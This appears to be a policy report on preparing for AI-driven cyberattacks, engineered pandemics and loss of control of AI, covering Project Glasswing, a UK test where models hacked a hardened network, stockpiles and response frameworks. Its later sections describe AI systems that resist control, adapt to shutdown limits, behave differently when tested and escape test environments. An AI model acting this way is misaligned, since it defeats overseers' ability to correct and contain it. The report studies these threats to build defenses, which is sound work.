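In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had a similar model. It later added about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications organizations.

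Within a month the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Because most browsers update themselves, repairs like these can reach most users within days.

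Progress was slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects. The table combines Anthropic's published counts with figures from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group.

| Open-source flaws of any severity | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
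| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known repair doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received six or seven new reports for every repair they released. Some had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down. The true backlog is smaller than the table shows, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it and some reports are false alarms. But Anthropic (2026) warns that users may not have installed the available repairs.

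Companies that fix their own code move much faster because they do not have to wait for a volunteer to read a report. Customers of an Anthropic security product repaired more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using a weaker model than Mythos.

Outside experts have been critical. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public records in September. Its dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings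 to only 51.3 percent. Garrity's employer sells information about software flaws, so it competes with Anthropic for customers' attention, but he used Anthropic's own data and still considers the tools very valuable.

Most of the flaws seem to be real. Security firms hired by Anthropic confirmed 94 percent of the 6,376 they had reviewed by November. Software makers' patches are further evidence. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than 1,000 flaws in one month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

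A repair prevents an attack only if some attacker would have found the same flaw. This may be fairly common, since the records show that maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. If independent searchers keep finding the same flaws, criminals with similar models will probably find them too.

Undiscovered flaws may not be the main danger. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but said the attackers had used no new weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes how attackers combined freely available hacking tools with cheap models. For now, an organization probably gains more from installing existing patches and adding login checks than from searching for new flaws. Searching could matter more once attackers run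 out of easy targets.

### A test on a hardened network

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported how OpenAI's models had performed against Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no weak route left in on purpose, and it followed many standard defensive practices. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

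| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The newer model succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is very probably above 75 percent. Besides applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its test networks before.

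Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking help in the models' public versions. Automated controls were running, but no security staff were watching. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, so they began almost like an intruder who already had a foothold, though without passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access.

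The test had no security staff, and this matters most for judging defenses. Fifteen hours is long enough for an alert team to notice an intruder and disconnect the affected machines, and a model that forms and tests hypotheses is likely to leave some signs of its activity. Nobody knows how often a team would catch GPT-6.2 Astra, because the institute did not test it. The result does show that careful design is not enough when nobody is monitoring the network. At $168 a success, an attacker who had such a model without its safeguards could afford to try a great many networks.

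Defenders can use the same models. The AI Security Institute reports that in two weeks its staff used AI to find and fix several real problems in a copy of its own research platform, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. But defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, while a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network could lose its patient records. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects this imbalance to increase attacks. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

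### Running without the computers

Some repairs will come too late, so essential services need a way to keep going while their computers are down. In December 2015, hackers opened switches at substations in western Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They also disabled the remote controls, so crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the grid still had manual switches and staff who knew how to use them.

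A water tower holds enough water for several hours or more, which gives water company staff time to open valves and start pumps on site. The main limit is the number of staff, since one operator at a screen may oversee dozens of pumping stations. Hospitals can use generators, paper charts and printed lists of each patient's medicines, but they treat fewer patients this way. Shops can take cash, or use card terminals that store payments until the network returns, but someone has to bear the loss if a customer's account turns out to be empty.

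A company can also separate the network that runs its machinery from the one that handles email. The strictest version uses a device that lets measurements out but physically cannot let commands in. Separation means that engineers can no longer fix a pump from home and that updates take longer to install. People also tend to weaken it over time by adding connections to save a trip. Even specialists make mistakes in separating networks. The setup error in the Zero Energy test was of this general kind, as were some of the gaps through which AI models escaped from test environments earlier in 2026.

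If an attack damages a large power transformer, a replacement can take two years or more, because these transformers can weigh hundreds of tons and manufacturers build many of them to order. A few shared spares could shorten a regional blackout considerably, but only if utilities have agreed on a common design and on who gets the spares first.

Fallbacks decay when nobody uses them. Suppose a hospital's fallback for a computer outage needs a working generator, fresh fuel, a current printout of medicines, enough paper forms and staff who know the procedure. If each independently has a 90 percent chance of being in order, the chance that all five are is only 59 percent. The remedy is to practice by switching the computers off for an hour, which is unpopular because it disrupts work. There is little public data on what fallbacks cost or how they perform in exercises, so it is hard to tell which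 hospitals or utilities could manage without their computers.

### Three proposals for infrastructure

Estonia suffered a national cyberattack in 2007 and has thought about this for longer than most countries. Raieste and colleagues, a group of Estonian officials, executives and academics, propose that a government designate a "Minimum Viable State", the handful of functions whose loss would endanger lives, the financial system, public order or the working of the state. Each function would have a rehearsed fallback. A regulator could suspend an unsafe service or force it into its fallback, and defenders would receive legal authority in advance to act within hours, with a review afterwards.

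The group aims to make attacks "non-decisive", since it accepts that no country can stop them all. This is a sensible aim for a poorer defender, and a short list of services makes rehearsal affordable. Keeping the list short is hard, because every ministry and industry has a reason to want its own service on it. PCAST, a council of science advisers to the US president, has similarly recommended that the government define the minimum level of each essential service that operators must be able to deliver. A hospital could then plan for a stated number of days without the grid, instead of trying to meet a vague duty to be resilient.

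*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) examines the risk from AI that infrastructure companies adopt themselves. It compares this adoption with the 1990s, when utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. AI increasingly helps run power and communications networks, while the data centers that run the AI need power, water and communications. A blackout could therefore disable AI that engineers need to restore power. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be left who can take over if it fails.

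Pendleton and colleagues want companies to build in safeguards while they are still installing AI systems, because changing course later could be prohibitively expensive. The Swiss shelter rule supports their argument about cost, since a shelter is cheapest when the builder is already pouring the foundation. A power company could keep its manual controls when it installs an AI system, instead of removing them and paying to restore them ten years later.

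At RAND, Jackson likewise puts more weight on how people deploy AI than on how companies develop it. He wants individuals, firms and local governments to act as well as national ones, and draws on American preparations against terrorism after 2001. He suggests adapting the "See Something, Say Something" campaign, which asked the public to report suspicious behavior, so that people report problems caused by AI. A phone line for such reports would be cheap, but the public is unlikely to notice a fault inside a power company's software. Reports from the company's own engineers would probably be much more useful.

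### Firms that protect other people

Many companies have too little reason to pay for any of this. Suppose a water company has one serious outage every ten years. Each outage costs the company $1 million and its customers $20 million, and a fallback costing $300,000 a year would prevent it. The fallback would save the company an average of $100,000 a year, so it looks like a bad investment to the company. It would save the customers an average of $2 million a year, but they don't make the decision and usually can't switch to another supplier.

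The year 2000 fault was easier in this respect because a company that ignored it risked losing its own billing system on a known day. Open-source software is harder still because a volunteer whose code runs inside thousands of products bears almost none of the damage from a flaw and earns nothing for fixing it. Anthropic has supported a foundation program that helps these volunteers handle reports of flaws, and large companies that depend on the code could afford to do far more.

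The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for long-standing weaknesses, and in *Cyber chief* (2026) it warned of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Raieste and colleagues propose a mandatory security baseline for every regulated organization and stricter rules for the systems a country cannot do without. Binding rules seem right for utilities, which can usually spread the cost across their customers in small amounts. Inspectors must test whether the fallback works, or companies will satisfy the rules with written plans alone.

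### Judging the measures by the six questions

| Question | Repairing software | Fallbacks for infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Useful if only partly built? | Yes across many organizations, less so within one network | Yes, each site benefits separately |
| Useful if the catastrophe never comes? | Yes, against ordinary crime | Yes, in storms and equipment failures |
| Works without most people acting? | Yes where updates install themselves | Yes, but trained staff must act |
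| Keeps pace at a bearable cost? | Uncertain | Mostly |
| Tested, with a measurable result? | Finding flaws, yes; preventing attacks, hardly | In a few real attacks, rarely in published exercises |
| Avoids provoking rivals or licensing risk? | Mostly | Yes |

Both measures do better than most of Cold War civil defense, mainly because they are useful every year. A government can therefore spend on them without knowing how likely an AI catastrophe is.

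Partial repair is less dependable than partial sheltering. Sheltering 40 percent of Americans would have protected those people whatever happened to the rest, but if a network's owner closes nine of ten ways in, a patient attacker can use the tenth. Zero Energy was designed to have no way in, and two models found one. This is a reason to combine repair with separated networks and staff who watch for intruders, so that one remaining flaw doesn't expose everything.

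The hardest question is whether repairs can keep pace with attacks. Raieste and colleagues argue that matching attackers dollar for dollar is hopeless because automated attacks multiply while the defender's work grows steadily. However, one repair to a program like Firefox can protect every user at almost no extra cost, an advantage that shelters never had. Defenders could eventually get ahead if programs contain a limited number of serious flaws and developers add new ones more slowly. Neither condition is certain, especially now that AI writes so much new code. A hand-operated valve doesn't depend on software repairs, and even a more capable AI model can't hack it.

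Repairing a hospital's software threatens no other country, although it removes flaws that foreign intelligence agencies might have used. The worry that preparedness encourages risk-taking applies more to AI developers. Anthropic presented Glasswing as a head start for defenders before similar models spread, and said in May that it would make models of this class generally available once it had much stronger safeguards. A developer could treat a repair program as a reason to release a dangerous model sooner, but that would be a poor reason, because only 12 percent of the reported open-source flaws were known to be repaired by November.

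## Preparing for pandemics, natural or made with AI

The nuclear war that civil defense planned for never happened, but some feared pandemics have. In 1976 the US government vaccinated 45 million people against a pandemic that never happened. In 2020 COVID-19 spread after years of warnings, and many countries had few usable masks in stock. Both cases are relevant to preparing for a disease made with the help of AI.

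### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976, laboratories identified a new influenza virus, similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It had infected more than 200 of them, and nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) explains why officials felt they had to decide quickly about a vaccine. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs and had just finished the year's production. Once they slaughtered the roosters, as they normally did, they could not resume production for several months.

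The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, proposed vaccinating the whole country. It argued in a memo that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford agreed, and Congress provided $137 million (roughly $800 million at today's prices). The campaign vaccinated about a fifth of Americans in ten weeks.

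The pandemic never came, and doctors found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials stopped the campaign on December 16. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* puts the excess at about ten cases per million vaccinations, which implies some 450 extra cases. Since the disease kills 3 to 10 percent of patients, the vaccine probably caused 14 to 45 deaths.

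A rough calculation suggests that the gamble was reasonable. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed about 100,000 Americans. If a similar pandemic had come, and the vaccine had halved the risk of death for the fifth of the population who took it, the campaign would have saved about 10,000 lives. The vaccine caused 30 deaths, so the campaign would be expected to save more lives than it took if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.3 percent.

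But the government could have made the vaccine and kept it in storage, as one member of the CDC's advisory committee suggested. Officials feared that the virus would then spread faster than they could vaccinate, which was a fair worry in March. By October the virus had not reappeared for eight months, and the case for waiting was much stronger. Sencer, the CDC director who lost his job over the campaign, has an obvious interest in defending it, but he and Millar accept that the decision to start vaccinating is open to serious question.

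The campaign also had trouble with public trust before anyone knew about the nerve disease. Newspapers reported its cost as $1.9 billion, the total of the whole spending bill that included it. The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits, which made people suspect that something was wrong with it. In January, before the outbreak, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate anyone harmed by a recommended vaccine, but an official wrote "This is not a problem" in a note and sent the proposal back.

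Then three elderly people died after getting their shots at the same clinic. Investigators found no link to the vaccine. Among 45 million Americans, roughly a thousand died each day in 1976, so hundreds of people would have died within a day of vaccination by coincidence alone. A *New York Times* article called the program a "fiasco", and the name stuck. It is unclear how much, or for how long, the episode reduced trust in vaccines generally.

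Something similar happened in 2009, when another swine flu did cause a pandemic, but a milder one than experts had feared. Much of the vaccine arrived after infections had peaked, and many countries had large amounts left over. *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* describes a "crisis of public trust" that followed. In France, where people argued over the cost and safety of the campaign, only 8 percent of the population took the vaccine, according to *Vaccine hesitancy among general practitioners in Southern France*.

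### Masks that nobody replaced

The 2009 pandemic also used up much of the American reserve of N95 masks, which filter out about 95 percent of airborne particles. The Strategic National Stockpile, the federal store of medicines and medical supplies, distributed 85 million of them, and the government never substantially restocked, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. When COVID-19 arrived, about 12 million were left to send out. By March 24, 2020, the stockpile had shipped 90 percent of its relevant supplies, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023).

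Replacing the 85 million masks at the pre-pandemic price of under a dollar each would have cost less than 2 percent of the nearly $5 billion that GAO says the government committed to other stockpile purchases between 2015 and 2021. Most of that money went to products for anthrax and smallpox. The stockpile's managers prioritized products that nobody could buy commercially. This policy was sensible for an anthrax attack in one city, but it failed in a pandemic because every country wanted the same masks at once.

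Still, restocking would not have met the need. *Development, manufacturing, and preliminary validation of a reusable half-face respirator* cites a 2015 CDC study, which estimated that a severe respiratory pandemic would require 1.7 to 7.3 billion disposable masks. Even with the missing 85 million, the country would have had about 6 percent of the lower figure.

The government had even rehearsed the shortage in August 2019, when federal agencies and states held Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise about an imaginary flu pandemic. The exercise showed that manufacturers could not meet demand and that other countries would keep supplies for their own citizens. Officials circulated the findings in January 2020, the month of the first American COVID-19 cases. The health department placed its first bulk order for N95 masks on March 12, according to Fortune (2020). Planners had also assumed that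 doctors would recognize the next pandemic by its symptoms, as with flu, so the stockpile had hardly any testing supplies. Tests were needed for COVID-19 because people could spread the virus without feeling ill.

Other countries had let their stocks run down too. *At the Epicenter of COVID-19* reports that Australia's stock fell from 40 million masks in 2009 to 12 million in January 2020. In England only a third of the masks in the pandemic stockpile were usable, and Scotland had none of the most protective type, according to the Irish Examiner's *£10bn wasted amid scramble for covid PPE procurement, UK inquiry finds*. The British authorities then hurriedly bought about £15 billion of protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026). The inquiry blamed inadequate plans that nobody had tested in an exercise.

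Some of the expired masks elsewhere were probably still good. When American researchers tested stockpiled respirators past their expiry dates, 98 percent of the models still met federal standards, according to *Strategies for Optimizing the Supply of N95 Filtering Facepiece Respirators*. Testing old stock is much cheaper than replacing it, but someone has to be responsible for it.

### Preparedness scores and actual deaths

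The Global Health Security Index rates countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Early studies, including *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that such scores had little relation to COVID-19 deaths. Some found more deaths in countries with higher scores.

These raw comparisons were misleading because countries with high scores tend to have older populations and to report a larger share of their deaths. By one estimate, high-income countries reported about 75 percent of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9 percent. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They divided each country's excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) by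 the number expected if its people had died of COVID-19 at American rates for their age. A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as expected.

Before the age adjustment, the correlation between preparedness and deaths was +0.11, which could easily be chance. Afterwards it was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths, though the score accounted for only about 15 percent of the differences in deaths between countries. The result did not hold when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Isaac also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that helped create the index.

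In a follow-up, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found that countries with a 10 percent higher score had about 10 percent fewer deaths in the first 300 days, but the margin of error extended to no difference in deaths. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that the correlation in the larger EU countries and Britain changed from +0.52 early in the pandemic to −0.55 by July 2021.

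Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, reached a different conclusion using data from the same institute as Ledesma and colleagues. They compared 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting for age, income, altitude and other conditions. None of the preparedness scores had a meaningful link to how many people caught the virus or what share of them died, but higher trust was linked to fewer infections. They estimate that if people everywhere had trusted each other at least as much as Danes do, infections might have been 40 percent lower, assuming trust was the cause.

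*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on deaths. It covers only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records and available scores. Countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but this link mostly disappeared when rich and middle-income countries were analyzed separately. The score therefore seems to measure mainly how rich and well run a country is. The 2023 study supports this, since its strongest correlation was with government effectiveness (−0.60), while the correlation with practicing response plans was only −0.12.

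A health minister therefore cannot expect to save lives just by raising the country's score, though preparedness itself may still be useful. An index of preparedness for AI would have the same weakness until somebody checked it against real emergencies.

### The research behind the vaccines

Earlier research did much better than the stockpiles. The most widely used American COVID-19 vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), which causes the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus so that the immune system learns to recognize it. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, searched grants and contracts back to 1985 for work on the inventions behind these vaccines, including the fatty particles that carry the mRNA, changes that stop the body from attacking it, and knowledge of the shape of the virus's spike protein.

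Researchers found $337 million of US public spending directly related to mRNA vaccines before the pandemic. The government then spent another $31.6 billion, nearly all of it on doses. COVID-19 vaccines of all kinds prevented an estimated 20 million deaths worldwide in their first year. If the earlier American research accounts for 1 percent of these, it cost less than $1,700 per life saved.

That figure understates the cost because it counts only the research that turned out to matter. Lalani and colleagues also found $5.9 billion in indirectly related grants. Including them raises the cost to about $31,000 per life, which is still very cheap. The scientists were working on rabies, Zika, HIV and a common lung infection in babies, and hardly any were preparing for COVID-19, so the research would have been worth something even without a pandemic.

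### How AI may raise the biological risk

AI models can explain published biology to people without training and help them work out why an experiment failed. Specialized models can also design new proteins. These abilities are hard to restrict because they also help people develop medicines. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI had overtaken PhD-level experts on some tests of knowledge relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that people could consistently get around the safeguards on such models.

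However, a model that scores well on tests may not enable someone to make a pathogen, which also takes materials, equipment and manual skill. In a randomized trial in mid-2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. About 5 percent of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with AI did somewhat better on most individual steps. The result is reassuring about the models of 2025, but today's models are far more capable.

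Companies that run their models on their own servers can at least monitor users and improve the safeguards. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that developers cannot recall such a model after release. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If so, refusals by the leading companies' models delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a year at most, and other defenses have to be ready by then.

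### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order custom DNA by mail. A company that screens its orders compares each one with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks the customer if something matches. Free screening software exists, so the main expense is paying experts to review the matches.

Tests have exposed serious gaps in the screening of DNA orders. In a 2024 study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 flu virus, and 36 of 38 companies sent them. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft scientists reported that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers patched it, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. But companies will have to keep updating their software as the design tools improve, and customers can increasingly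 make DNA on machines in their own laboratories instead of ordering it.

Screening also works only if nearly every company takes part, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 the president ordered those rules revised. In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed worldwide screening as a research priority.

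### Finding an outbreak early

Many infected people shed virus into the sewers, often before they see a doctor. Laboratories can test sewage for known viruses or, at greater expense, read all the genetic material in a sample to look for something new. Clinics find outbreaks by testing patients, as happened with the Fort Dix recruits.

Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every three and a half days, a warning two weeks earlier lets officials act when there are a sixteenth as many cases. In 2022, laboratories found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone was known to be paralyzed, and health officials offered an extra vaccine dose to all children aged one to nine. Jang and colleagues found that early detection was one of only two parts of the preparedness score with a clear link to fewer deaths in 2021. This evidence is suggestive at best,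 because the study covered only 59 countries and its six scores overlap.

The American wastewater program cost about $125 million a year in 2025, or 37 cents per person, and the White House proposed cutting it to about $25 million. The system mostly tests for diseases that doctors already know, so it could miss an engineered one. Even when it detects a disease, it only gives officials more time to respond. Officials in 1976 learned about the new virus within weeks, but they still did not know whether it would spread.

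### Masks and cleaner air

Masks and air filters work against a new airborne disease before anyone has identified it. A reusable rubber respirator costs roughly $30 and needs only new filters, so equipping 20 million essential workers would cost about $600 million. The 1.7 billion disposable masks in the CDC's lower estimate would cost more than twice as much and expire within several years. Hospitals could also keep a few months' supply of masks and use the oldest first, so that few expire.

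The protection masks give in practice is less clear. In a trial published in 2022, health workers in 29 hospitals and clinics wore either N95s or ordinary medical masks while treating COVID-19 patients. About 9 percent of the N95 group and 10 percent of the medical-mask group caught the virus. The trial was too small to rule out a sizable benefit, and many participants may have been infected at home, where they weren't wearing masks.

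Filters and ventilation protect people without requiring them to do anything. Suppose ventilation replaces the air in a classroom twice an hour, and a $250 portable filter cleans the equivalent of four more roomfuls an hour. Together they remove airborne virus three times as fast as ventilation alone, so about a third as much builds up. The filter does much less for someone sitting beside a coughing classmate.

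Buterin's estimate that cleaner air could cut the spread of a disease 4-fold seems optimistic. If half of all infections happen in rooms with air filters, and the filters prevent two-thirds of those, total spread falls by a third, or 1.5-fold. That would be enough to stop a typical seasonal flu, in which each patient infects about 1.3 others, but not the original COVID-19 virus, for which the number was nearer 3. In a 2024 trial in three Australian nursing homes, residents with filters in their rooms had 43 percent fewer respiratory infections, but with only 135 residents, the difference could have been due to chance. Larger trials would cost little compared with refitting millions of buildings.

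In 2023 the American society of heating and ventilation engineers published a standard for how much clean air a building needs during an outbreak. It is voluntary unless a state or city adopts it, and most buildings still have ventilation designed for comfort.

### Faster vaccines

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Russia approved a vaccine that August, before any large trial, and Britain authorized the first mRNA vaccine in December, eleven months after the sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, wants to cut those eleven months to 100 days by preparing vaccine designs, trial sites and factories for whole families of viruses in advance. In 2021 it set out a five-year, $3.5 billion plan.

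Even 100 days is a long time in an uncontrolled outbreak. If infections doubled every three and a half days, one case could in principle become more than 300 million. If masks, cleaner air and other measures slowed the doubling time to a week, one case would become about 20,000. A fast vaccine is therefore far more useful when other measures slow the spread.

American support for this work has become uncertain. The health department canceled nearly $500 million of mRNA vaccine projects in August 2025. In *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research*, Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026) still counted 178 active grants worth $1.65 billion, but warned that political scrutiny threatened the field.

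### Judging the defenses by the six questions

| Question | DNA screening | Early detection | Protective equipment | Cleaner indoor air | Fast vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful if only partly built? | Much less | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Useful if the catastrophe never comes? | Little | Yes | Only if used in rotation | Yes | Yes |
| Works without most people acting? | Yes | Yes, but officials must respond | No | Yes | No |
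| Keeps pace at a bearable cost? | Uncertain | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Tested, with a measurable result? | Yes, with failures | In real outbreaks | Yes, unclear in practice | Only in small trials | Yes, in COVID-19 |
| Avoids provoking rivals or licensing risk? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

Cleaner air rates best overall, although the evidence on how many infections it prevents is weak. It works on any airborne germ, natural or designed, and reduces colds and flu every winter. Vaccines have saved far more lives, but only among people willing to take them. They are also the only option listed that raises a security worry, because some vaccine research involves growing dangerous pathogens. A laboratory could leak them, or a rival could mistake the research for weapons work.

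Medical stockpiles have the same problem as the fallout shelters' food and water. If all goes well, nobody opens them, voters give the government no credit for them, and no one notices when they expire. Some are still worth having, such as smallpox vaccine, which hospitals have no everyday use for and which would arrive too late if a government ordered it only after an attack. But, like Britain with its gas masks, a country can end up best prepared for an attack that never comes and short of basic supplies for a different disaster. Medical masks are easier to maintain than smallpox vaccine because hospitals use them every day, so a law requiring each hospital to hold three months' supply would keep the stock fresh without an annual vote in Congress.

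A building code could do the same for indoor air. If it applied only to new buildings, it would take decades to reach most people, as the Swiss shelters did. But portable filters could cover schools and nursing homes within a year or two. The United States has roughly three million public school classrooms, so a $250 filter in each would cost about $750 million, close to what the 1976 vaccination campaign cost in today's money.

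## Emergency plans for loss of control of AI, and household supplies

Among preparations for AI catastrophe, government plans for regaining control of an AI system and official advice to keep food and water at home closely resemble Cold War civil defense. The plans depend on officials giving orders that nobody has ever given, and the advice helps only if families follow it.

### From detection to recovery

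Most plans for loss of control borrow the stages that companies go through after a hack. Someone has to notice a problem (detection) and confirm that an out-of-control AI system is causing it (verification). Responders then limit what the system can do (containment) and remove it, so that the problem doesn't return when they lift the restrictions. Finally, they repair the damage from both the incident and the response (recovery).

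Gruetzemacher recommends different kinds of containment for accidents and for AI systems that resist control. An accident might involve trading agents at several banks that react to each other's sales until a market collapses. Nobody intends this, and it ends once something separates the agents. He proposes circuit breakers for such cases, which act automatically when a reading passes a preset limit and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have them. An AI system that is trying to keep operating could adapt to a preset limit. For this kind of system, he proposes deliberate escalation, in which officials take increasingly drastic steps, get approval from a higher level for each one, and keep it in place until they confirm that the threat is gone.

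He also sorts incidents into three classes, according to how drastic a response they justify.

| Class | Scale of the response | For an accident | For an AI system that resists control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data center | Automatic off switches, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating the system |
| 1 | Many data centers, parts of the network, robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Cutting off networks and computing power |
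| 2 | Whole countries | Shutdowns coordinated between countries | Shutting down electricity and factories |

Officials should use a class of response only when the incident threatens about as much harm as the response would cause. This rule is sensible, but it requires them to estimate both harms during the incident. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, and says the response should still work if others do those stages badly. That is plausible for isolating one data center but hard to accept for cutting off a country's electricity, which he says requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real.

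### The RAND and Apollo proposals

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), focuses more on the early stages. It found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. AI developers do most of the monitoring themselves, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The report recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommends regular drills and protection for employees who report problems.

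Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, concentrates on limiting what an AI system could do if it went wrong. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an AI system's owner ask where the system works, what it can reach and what it may do without permission. For example, a hospital that uses an AI agent to order medicines could give it the stock list but not the patient records, and have a pharmacist approve any large order.

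Stix and colleagues also distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great harm and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. These distinctions are useful because some definitions of loss of control are very broad. The definition in a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes AI systems behaving contrary to their instructions, which happens all the time. Officials who hear too many alarms about such behavior may start to ignore them, as Londoners ignored air raid sirens.

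Apollo's approach seems the better place to start, because restrictions on an AI system work even if nobody detects a problem in time. But Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic competition to push people to give AI systems more access. They think society will probably reach a point where some trigger could lead an AI system to cause a catastrophe, and safeguards would then have to hold indefinitely. If the safeguards failed, governments would need the thresholds and drills that RAND recommends.

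China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Chinese law divides emergency work into preparation, early warning, response and recovery, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Officials therefore have familiar procedures to follow in an AI emergency, but they may not know how to contain an AI system.

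### What officials found in exercises

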